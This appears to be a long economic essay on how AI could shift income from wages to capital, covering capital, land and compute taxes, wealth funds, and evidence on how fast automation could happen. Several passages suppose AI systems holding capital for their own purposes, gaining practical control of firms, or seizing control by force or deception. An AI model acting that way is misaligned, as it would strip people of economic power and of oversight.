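Owners can respond to a tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She can't move her factories, but she can put all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, she needs around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If capital earns 100% a year, she needs a year at most.

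Fast depreciation makes it easier for owners of AI capital to leave a high-tax country. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, an owner who stopped replacing them would have less than half of that value left in the country after two years. Owners can also put factories that need no workers in places where nobody lives, possibly including international waters and outer space.

Governments can punish tax havens today because most are small. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In an economy that grows by accumulating capital, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel think coordination between governments will therefore become more necessary and harder, and they have only a faint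 hope that AI will help them monitor and enforce an agreement.

The danger of wealth moving abroad to avoid tax varies a lot by type of tax. A tax on residents' spending applies wherever their factories are, so they can escape it only by moving abroad themselves. Data centres also need electricity and land, and a shortage of either could tie them to particular countries.

### Who would pay a capital tax

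Albrecht objects that a global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital but couldn't make them save. If owners insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until scarcity raises the return to that level, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages.

Suppose savers require a 4% annual return after tax and equipment loses 5% of its value each year, so a machine has to earn 9% of its price annually. A 50% tax on the owner's net income raises the required earnings to 13%. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, firms eventually have 42% less capital. If output was originally 100, wages fall from 67 to 55 and the tax raises about 8.5, so workers are worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax reduces capital.

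This is a serious problem for a heavy capital tax while most people still live on wages. But the objection depends on savers refusing to accept even slightly less than 4%, and the rise in owners' returns that Moll and colleagues estimated suggests savers are more flexible. The objection also weakens as wages approach zero. Albrecht argues that capital taxes would not help workers even then, but people with no wages to lose would gain from whatever the tax raised.

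He also notes, crediting the economist Basil Halperin, that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that a consumption tax could equalise what people have after tax. Their claim about the "only way" therefore holds at most for inequality in wealth and pre-tax income. They care about these kinds of inequality because they want ordinary people to keep some of the power that comes with owning capital.

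### Land, monopoly profits and compute

Taxing land avoids both problems, since landlords can't move it abroad or produce less of it. But revenue would be limited. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of income, and nobody would want to own them if a tax took more than that. In the opening example, 5% of the doubled output is 10, a quarter of what workers lost. Taxing urban land would raise some additional revenue, as would any future scarcity of land.

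Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to anything that earns more than its owner would need to be paid to provide it. Their examples include radio frequencies, satellite orbits, unique datasets and the profits of AI companies with little competition. A tax on the excess wouldn't discourage investment, but tax authorities would find the excess hard to measure, because a company with a huge profit may have a monopoly or may have succeeded at a risky venture that ruined many others.

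Compute taxes come in two kinds. A tax on owning chips is a tax on capital and discourages people from building data centres. A tax on the AI services that consumers buy, perhaps charged per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), works like a sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing services while people remain the main consumers, and would exempt businesses so that they don't avoid AI where it is the cheapest way to produce something. A tax on services could also be useful to countries without AI companies of their own, though it would raise little where people can't afford many AI services.

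Some economists want to tax AI to slow automation. Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes critically, calls a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for this purpose. Korinek and Lockwood agree that taxes could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but only while people's work is still worth a good deal. Choi and Connell (2026) argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that any fixed policy is too fragile, because nobody knows yet whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more valuable.

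### If AI systems hold the wealth

Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems owned most capital and used the proceeds for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on AI-held capital, including that year's growth, equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If $100 trillion of capital grew to $120 trillion in a year, people would receive $4.8 trillion. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time, the best rate for the same growth is about 11%.

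The model assumes that the government can collect the tax. That is a strong assumption when the taxpayer owns the entire capital stock, and it matters more than whether the right rate is 4% or 11%.

### Paying people an income or giving them capital

People's security would depend on whether anyone could withdraw their claim to a share of the wealth. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, is easy to withdraw because an ordinary law sets it. It is also expensive. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

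*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI profits could finance a basic income worth 11% of GDP once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. Raising the public's share of those profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the required productivity. Many people might still prefer a job. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 39% thought guaranteed public jobs were the best response to a world with almost no paid work, while 31% chose monthly payments.

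A public wealth fund holds shares on the population's behalf. Dynan and colleagues argue that such a fund would be harder to reverse than a tax, since a narrow majority can cut a tax rate but selling the public's shares would meet more political and legal obstacles. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying the public as a shareholder than to avoid paying taxes. They go to great lengths to shrink their taxable profits, but they do so to enrich their shareholders, who would include the public.

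A publicly owned fund can survive while people lose their payments from it. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the annual dividend, which reduced each resident's payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later. Norway's fund pays no individual dividend. The government spends part of the fund's return through the ordinary budget, so parliament decides each year who benefits.

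Individual capital grants give people legal title to capital. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI. Dynan and colleagues describe one version in which each person receives shares in a broad index fund at adulthood and can sell them at any time. A government would have to confiscate these shares to take them back, but their owner could sell them and lose the money in a bad investment or spend it within a year. Trammell and Patel suggest that a spending limit might be needed to stop families from using up the capital they will always depend on.

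| | What each person holds | How the claim could be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A payment set by law | An ordinary vote |
| Norway's fund | No individual claim | An ordinary budget vote |
| Alaska's fund | A yearly dividend | A budget vote or a veto |
| Account that gives a claim on a public fund | A claim she can't sell | A change in the law, which courts might block |
| Account holding shares | Legal title to the shares | Confiscation, though she could also sell or lose them |

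Holding title to shares therefore gives people the most protection from governments but the least from their own mistakes. It also doesn't guarantee them control, since one manager might vote the shares in everybody's accounts.

The main obstacle to capital grants is their size. At a 5% return, an income of $15,000 requires $300,000 of capital, which is roughly what Norway's fund holds per citizen. Giving that much to 340 million Americans would take about $100 trillion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as planning stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars each. If the public received half of both companies, each American would have about $3,000 in shares and could expect perhaps $150 a year in income. The stake would matter only if the companies grew enormously, though that is also when people would need it. A fund that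 bought the shares at market price would already be paying for much of that expected growth.

### What people proposed in 2026

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares. A company with 100 million shares might issue 10 million new ones to a public fund, which would own about 9% of the company without the company paying any cash. Senator Bernie Sanders cited their work when he announced an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, he announced it in an op-ed before he had introduced the bill.

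A one-time tax can't reduce investment that has already happened. But Korinek and Lockwood point out that such a tax looks like expropriation, and investors who expect another one will invest less. The law would also have to define an AI company, which Dynan and colleagues call a daunting challenge.

According to the Cato Institute, President Trump has said that AI companies should "give something back to the public". Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has argued that billionaires should support a good version of progressive taxation because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Neither statement commits anyone to a particular tax. Companies could also adopt windfall clauses, which are promises to share exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Lockwood include these clauses among their preparatory measures, but adopting them is voluntary.

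State governments may act sooner than Congress. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposed California tax that would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. Its supporters estimate that these billionaires recently paid only 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax. They also estimate that a permanent wealth tax would raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires moved away.

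The economists' best-known intervention, an open letter, names no tax or ownership scheme. Its signatories warn of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presented the letter on 13 July. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Korinek, who also co-wrote the tax proposals above, was on leave at Anthropic at the time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories.

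Two days later the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributed the broad agreement to tight and vague wording. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. The letter shows that many economists take the risk seriously, but not which of these remedies they would support.

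Critics also doubt that there is a problem to solve yet. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, points to the long stability of the American labour share and warns that higher taxes on capital would weaken investment. That is a good reason not to impose a heavy capital tax now, but a weaker argument against preparing one. If governments waited until owners had received most of the gains, those owners would be better placed to block the tax.

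Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small, for example with modest public purchases of shares, or passing laws that take effect automatically once capital's share of income exceeds a set level. Automatic laws would suit Choi and Connell's uncertainty better than a fixed tax would, and legislators could pass them before anyone knew exactly who would pay. Legislators would have to choose the measure carefully, because a law set to take effect when the labour share fell below 55% would already apply if it used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm business, but not if it used the labour share for the whole economy.

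## How soon any of this could happen

A law that takes effect automatically is useful only if legislators pass it before wages fall. How long they have depends on how quickly five steps happen. AI has to become able to do the work, firms have to adopt it, and somebody has to build the data centres and robots. Income then has to move from wages to capital, and ownership has to move too. An AI company can release a better model every few months, while a power station takes years to build and the dockworkers' contract runs until 2030. So even if AI becomes able to do the work very quickly, the other steps may not happen as fast.

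### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely shared measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, but it fails at about half the tasks of that length.

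*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes how quickly the horizon grew. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The next version, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR could say only that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, because the test had too few longer tasks to measure it properly.

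Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. The new test includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued, by about the summer of 2028 AI systems would be completing tasks that take a person a working year.

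These figures are much less exact than they look. METR has few very long tasks, and its staff often estimate how long those tasks would take people instead of timing anyone. For the model with the 12-hour estimate, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra.

The tasks also differ from most office work. AI companies improve their models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against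 the METR graph* criticises the common use of METR's results as evidence that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, because the benchmark measures software engineering.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At that rate, an AI system given a 40-hour week of 150 16-minute tasks would fail at about 30 of them, and a colleague would have to find out which ones.

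By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's test, 15 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Much of that gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A constant tenfold gap would amount to a delay of only about a year if task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months. More importantly, Naam found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. If AI performance on real work keeps improving more slowly than on the benchmark, the delay will keep growing.

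### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems could also shorten the first step by helping to build their successors. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much this was already happening. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

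Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

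Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

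Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were right, the company could be progressing only twice as fast. If AI made half of a 12-month research project 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for long experiments, the project would take six and a half months. It would take six months even if AI did its half instantly.

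The same arithmetic applies more strongly outside AI companies, where more of the work is physical or needs permission. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in Anthropic's research over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. That finding doesn't cover how fast a haulage firm can replace its dispatchers or a utility can connect a data centre.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that about 22% of firms were using it in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, six percentage points a year, every firm would be using AI in another 13 years.

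The figure counts a plumber who writes invoices with a chatbot the same as a bank that has replaced its call centre, so it doesn't measure how much work has been automated. Because most firms are small, the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI is probably higher.

Large companies are adopting AI agents fairly fast, but many have yet to earn anything from them. In the consulting firm McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

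Firms have often been slow to adopt new technology because they had to reorganise around it. AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it becomes good enough to fit into existing jobs. A company could then take on an AI system much as it takes on a contractor, without redesigning its offices or retraining its managers. New firms with no staff to replace could also undercut old ones. Hospitals and banks, however, need someone who is legally responsible for mistakes, and a system that fails at one task in five needs supervision. The Census trend is therefore a poor guide to what firms would do with much more reliable AI, but it shows that most firms haven't yet adopted the AI already available.

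### What has happened to jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (ConsumerAffairs, *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*, 2026) and the lowest rate since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000.

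The low rate is less reassuring than it looks. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* puts the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, at 170.5 million, about a million fewer than a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the same period. The number of people with jobs therefore hardly changed, and unemployment fell because fewer people were in the labour force. (A separate survey of employers does show modest job growth over the year.)

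The evidence so far suggests that AI has not discouraged people from looking for work, which could have hidden its effect in these figures. Economists mostly attribute the figures to retirement and President Trump's immigration crackdown, and the number of people who have given up because they think no jobs are available fell to 328,000 in November. Output also grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Fast growth with a flat number of jobs could mean that AI is raising productivity, but strong investment with few new workers would produce the same pattern.

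We should also be careful about attributing the results of any one jobs report to AI. In CBS News' *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November*, published a year earlier, the economist Heather Long named AI, tariffs and uncertainty as reasons why 700,000 more Americans were unemployed. Unemployment has fallen since then, even though AI systems have improved enormously.

The signs of trouble are clearer among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They use payroll records, so they can compare age groups and occupations in much finer detail than official surveys allow. Wu, however, finds no spike in unemployment among graduates.

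These results are compatible because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a sales assistant adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, but she isn't unemployed. The group is also small. If two million young people would normally work in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall is 380,000 people. Even if none of them found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gap alone also doesn't show how much of the shortfall AI caused, since employers may have cut junior hiring in those occupations for other reasons.

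The pattern does fit Drago and Laine's prediction that firms will stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects AI to affect hiring more widely soon. According to the Los Angeles Times, he forecasts that American employers will add only 50,000 jobs a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do and partly because of higher interest rates. Employment would still grow, but more slowly than this year's average of 70,000 jobs a month.

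### Data centres, power and robots

Even after AI can do a job, someone has to supply the machines to do it. Citadel Securities put AI investment in early 2026 at about $650 billion a year, or 2% of American GDP, which is very large by ordinary standards. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) use a figure of $252.3 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. They warn that this figure is a broad indicator of where money is going and doesn't directly measure new productive equipment, so comparing it with Citadel's estimate wouldn't give a growth rate.

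It is better to compare investment with the number of people these machines would have to replace. About 164 million Americans have jobs. If replacing each of them took $100,000 of equipment, the total would be about $16 trillion, or 25 years of investment at $650 billion a year. If investment doubled every year, owners could spend that much within five years, but they would be investing about $10 trillion in the fifth year, nearly a third of today's GDP. They would also have to replace the chips they bought first. The $100,000 is a round number, and the true cost could be far higher for a surgeon and far lower for a call-centre worker.

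Data centre construction is growing at close to that rate, though from a small base. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on it reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier.

The electricity needed depends on how much computing it takes to do a person's job. An AI system can work all 168 hours a week, while the average American private-sector employee works 34.4, so one machine could cover the hours of almost five people. Replacing every American worker would take about 34 million machines. If each used one kilowatt, including cooling, together they would need 34 gigawatts. That is somewhat less than the world's data centres used on average in 2024, based on the International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for the year. If each machine needed ten kilowatts, the total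 would be about seven times what those data centres used. Nobody knows which figure is closer, since no AI system yet does most people's whole jobs.

Robots will probably be the slowest part of automation, because computers can't lift a patient or fix a roof. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. If 55 million Americans do work that needs hands, and one robot can do the work of three of them, replacing them would take about 18 million robots, or 34 years of the world's output at the 2024 rate. If output doubled every year, it would take a little over five years, but the last doubling took about a decade. Today's industrial robots also mostly weld, carry and assemble things in factories, which is far from what a nurse or a plumber does.

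Trammell and Patel expect that robots that build robots could eventually speed this up a lot. Until then, people have to build the machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that electrical work makes up an estimated 45 to 70% of the cost of constructing a data centre. The United States will need roughly 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade, and replacements for 200,000 expected to retire. Construction workers on data centres already earn about 32% more than those on other projects.

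The early years of automation can strengthen some workers' bargaining position. American factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, after both cut jobs the year before. This resembles Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages rise while automated production still requires workers and fall later. High pay for electricians in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they will earn in 2036.

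### How fast the labour share could fall

If the labour share fell from 60% to 10% in five years, it would lose an average of ten percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm business fell from a little over 64% in 2001 to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, or less than half a point a year. The hypothetical fall is more than 20 times as fast. At the historical rate, falling from 53% to 10% would take almost a century.

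Such a fast fall could happen in two ways. Total pay could stay the same while output grows sixfold, which would require growth of 43% a year for five years. Or output could grow at an ordinary rate while pay collapses. If output grew by 4.3% a year, the rate for the third quarter of 2026, total pay would have to fall by 79% over five years. If everyone who still had a job earned the same as before, employers would have to cut about 26 million American jobs a year.

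Sixfold growth or a collapse in pay across the economy is hard to imagine without most of the robots and data centres already in place. Such growth needs far more energy, goods and transport than people can produce by hand, and such a collapse needs machines that can replace nurses and builders as well as programmers.

Automating only office work could still greatly reduce the labour share. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income, and office workers earn two thirds of that. If AI took over all office work and nothing else changed, the labour share would fall to 20%. But if manual work became the bottleneck and its pay doubled, the labour share would be 40%. Former office workers would compete for manual jobs and push that pay back down, though a lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician. The result depends on how quickly people can retrain compared with how quickly firms automate.

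Any of this would be slow to show up in the official figures. A fall of half a point in a quarter could be noise or the start of a collapse, and the series had already reached record lows before AI could have had much effect. A fall of two or three points a year for several years in a row would be very different from anything since 2001.

### How fast ownership could move

Wealth could become concentrated faster than saving alone would allow, because share prices can change overnight. Suppose AI companies make up 5% of a country's wealth, and the richest group owns 90% of them and 40% of everything else. The group then owns 42.5% of all wealth. If AI companies become ten times as valuable and nothing else changes, its share rises to 57%. Investors could cause that change within months by expecting large profits, and could reverse it as quickly if they changed their minds.

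A stock-market listing lets more people share in a company's later gains, but the gains from before the listing stay with founders, employees and early investors. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently had a very successful listing.

Further shifts in ownership take longer. In the earlier examples, a group of patient savers took 48 years to go from owning a tenth of all capital to owning half, and AI systems took between 16 and 82 years to go from 1% to half. The AI systems would also need legal title first, which no legislature has given them. Practical control could pass to AI systems much sooner, because a company doesn't need permission to let one make its decisions.

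An AI system could also take control by force or deception before most firms had automated anything. The AI researcher Paul Christiano now considers a takeover possible within six to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A takeover would also end people's economic leverage, but it wouldn't depend on wages or who owns shares, and economic data would give little warning of it.

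### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about AI often seem to disagree more than they do, because they are about different events.

| Who | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | Within one to five years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
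| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Amodei's forecast is the only one of these about jobs. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed Americans, 10 million more than now. Unemployment is slightly lower than when he made the forecast a year and a half ago, so nearly all of the change would have to happen by the middle of 2030. That is still possible, and judging by the data on young workers, it might begin with them. CitriniResearch's scenario has unemployment at 10.2% even earlier, in June 2028.

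The second forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

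METR's visit to Anthropic caused most of that change. The group infers from METR's best guesses that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If the overall speed-up were really 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80% of it, the figure would be about 1.24. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one uncertain, heavily redacted assessment could move back just as easily. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

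In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge weaknesses in their group's methods, writing that it is unclear what time horizon an AI system would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster and faster, which leads to vastly different predictions.

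*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of when an AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those of lawyers, managers and teachers. That is a much harder test than whether AI can do AI research. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

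Some economists doubt that even very capable AI would replace most workers soon. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be worth automating. This is a claim about firms' choices, so it could hold even if there were a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The claim would be wrong if computing power became so cheap that nobody needed to save it for the most valuable work.

Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress in AI capability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. In January, Cotra guessed that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, but models had apparently reached about a working week by November.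 Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, after companies had scaled up the newest training methods. When it was published, horizons were growing about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same rate, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

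Forecasts of job losses have mostly been too early. In 1979, Leontief expected involuntary unemployment. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but hospitals still employ them. AI did become good at reading many scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals had to decide whom to trust and who would be liable for mistakes. Replacing workers with a capable machine can easily take longer than building the machine, though it needn't always, especially if future AI systems can do the rest of the job too.

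### How the steps fit together

The table gives a rough time for each step. The fast figures are judgments based on the examples above, and most of the slow ones assume that a present trend continues.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all office work | 1 to 3 years | About 25 years |
| Firms use it for most of that work | 3 to 5 more years | More than 13 years |
| Robots do most manual work | 5 to 10 years after capable robots exist | Several decades |
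| The labour share falls to 10% | 5 to 10 years, partly alongside the steps above | Almost a century |
| Ownership concentrates among people | Months, through share prices | About 50 years |
| AI systems hold title to half of all capital | 16 years after the law allows it | More than 80 years, or never |

The steps overlap, so adding these times together would overstate the total. Firms adopt AI for translation while it still fails at tax law, and builders start on data centres years before anyone needs them. Progress in one step can also speed up another. Better AI could design better robots and help engineers plan power lines, although it can't make concrete set or a town approve a new substation much faster.

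In the fast case, AI could do nearly all office work by about 2029, and firms could have automated most of it by the early 2030s. Automating most manual work would take until the mid-2030s at the earliest, if capable robots went into production around 2030. Office workers could therefore lose their leverage several years before electricians and dockworkers, who might still be able to stop an industry for part of that time.

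Governments and AI companies can also change these dates. Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A slowdown at the leading companies would delay the first step, but it might delay the second much less, because most firms have yet to use existing AI systems for much of their work.
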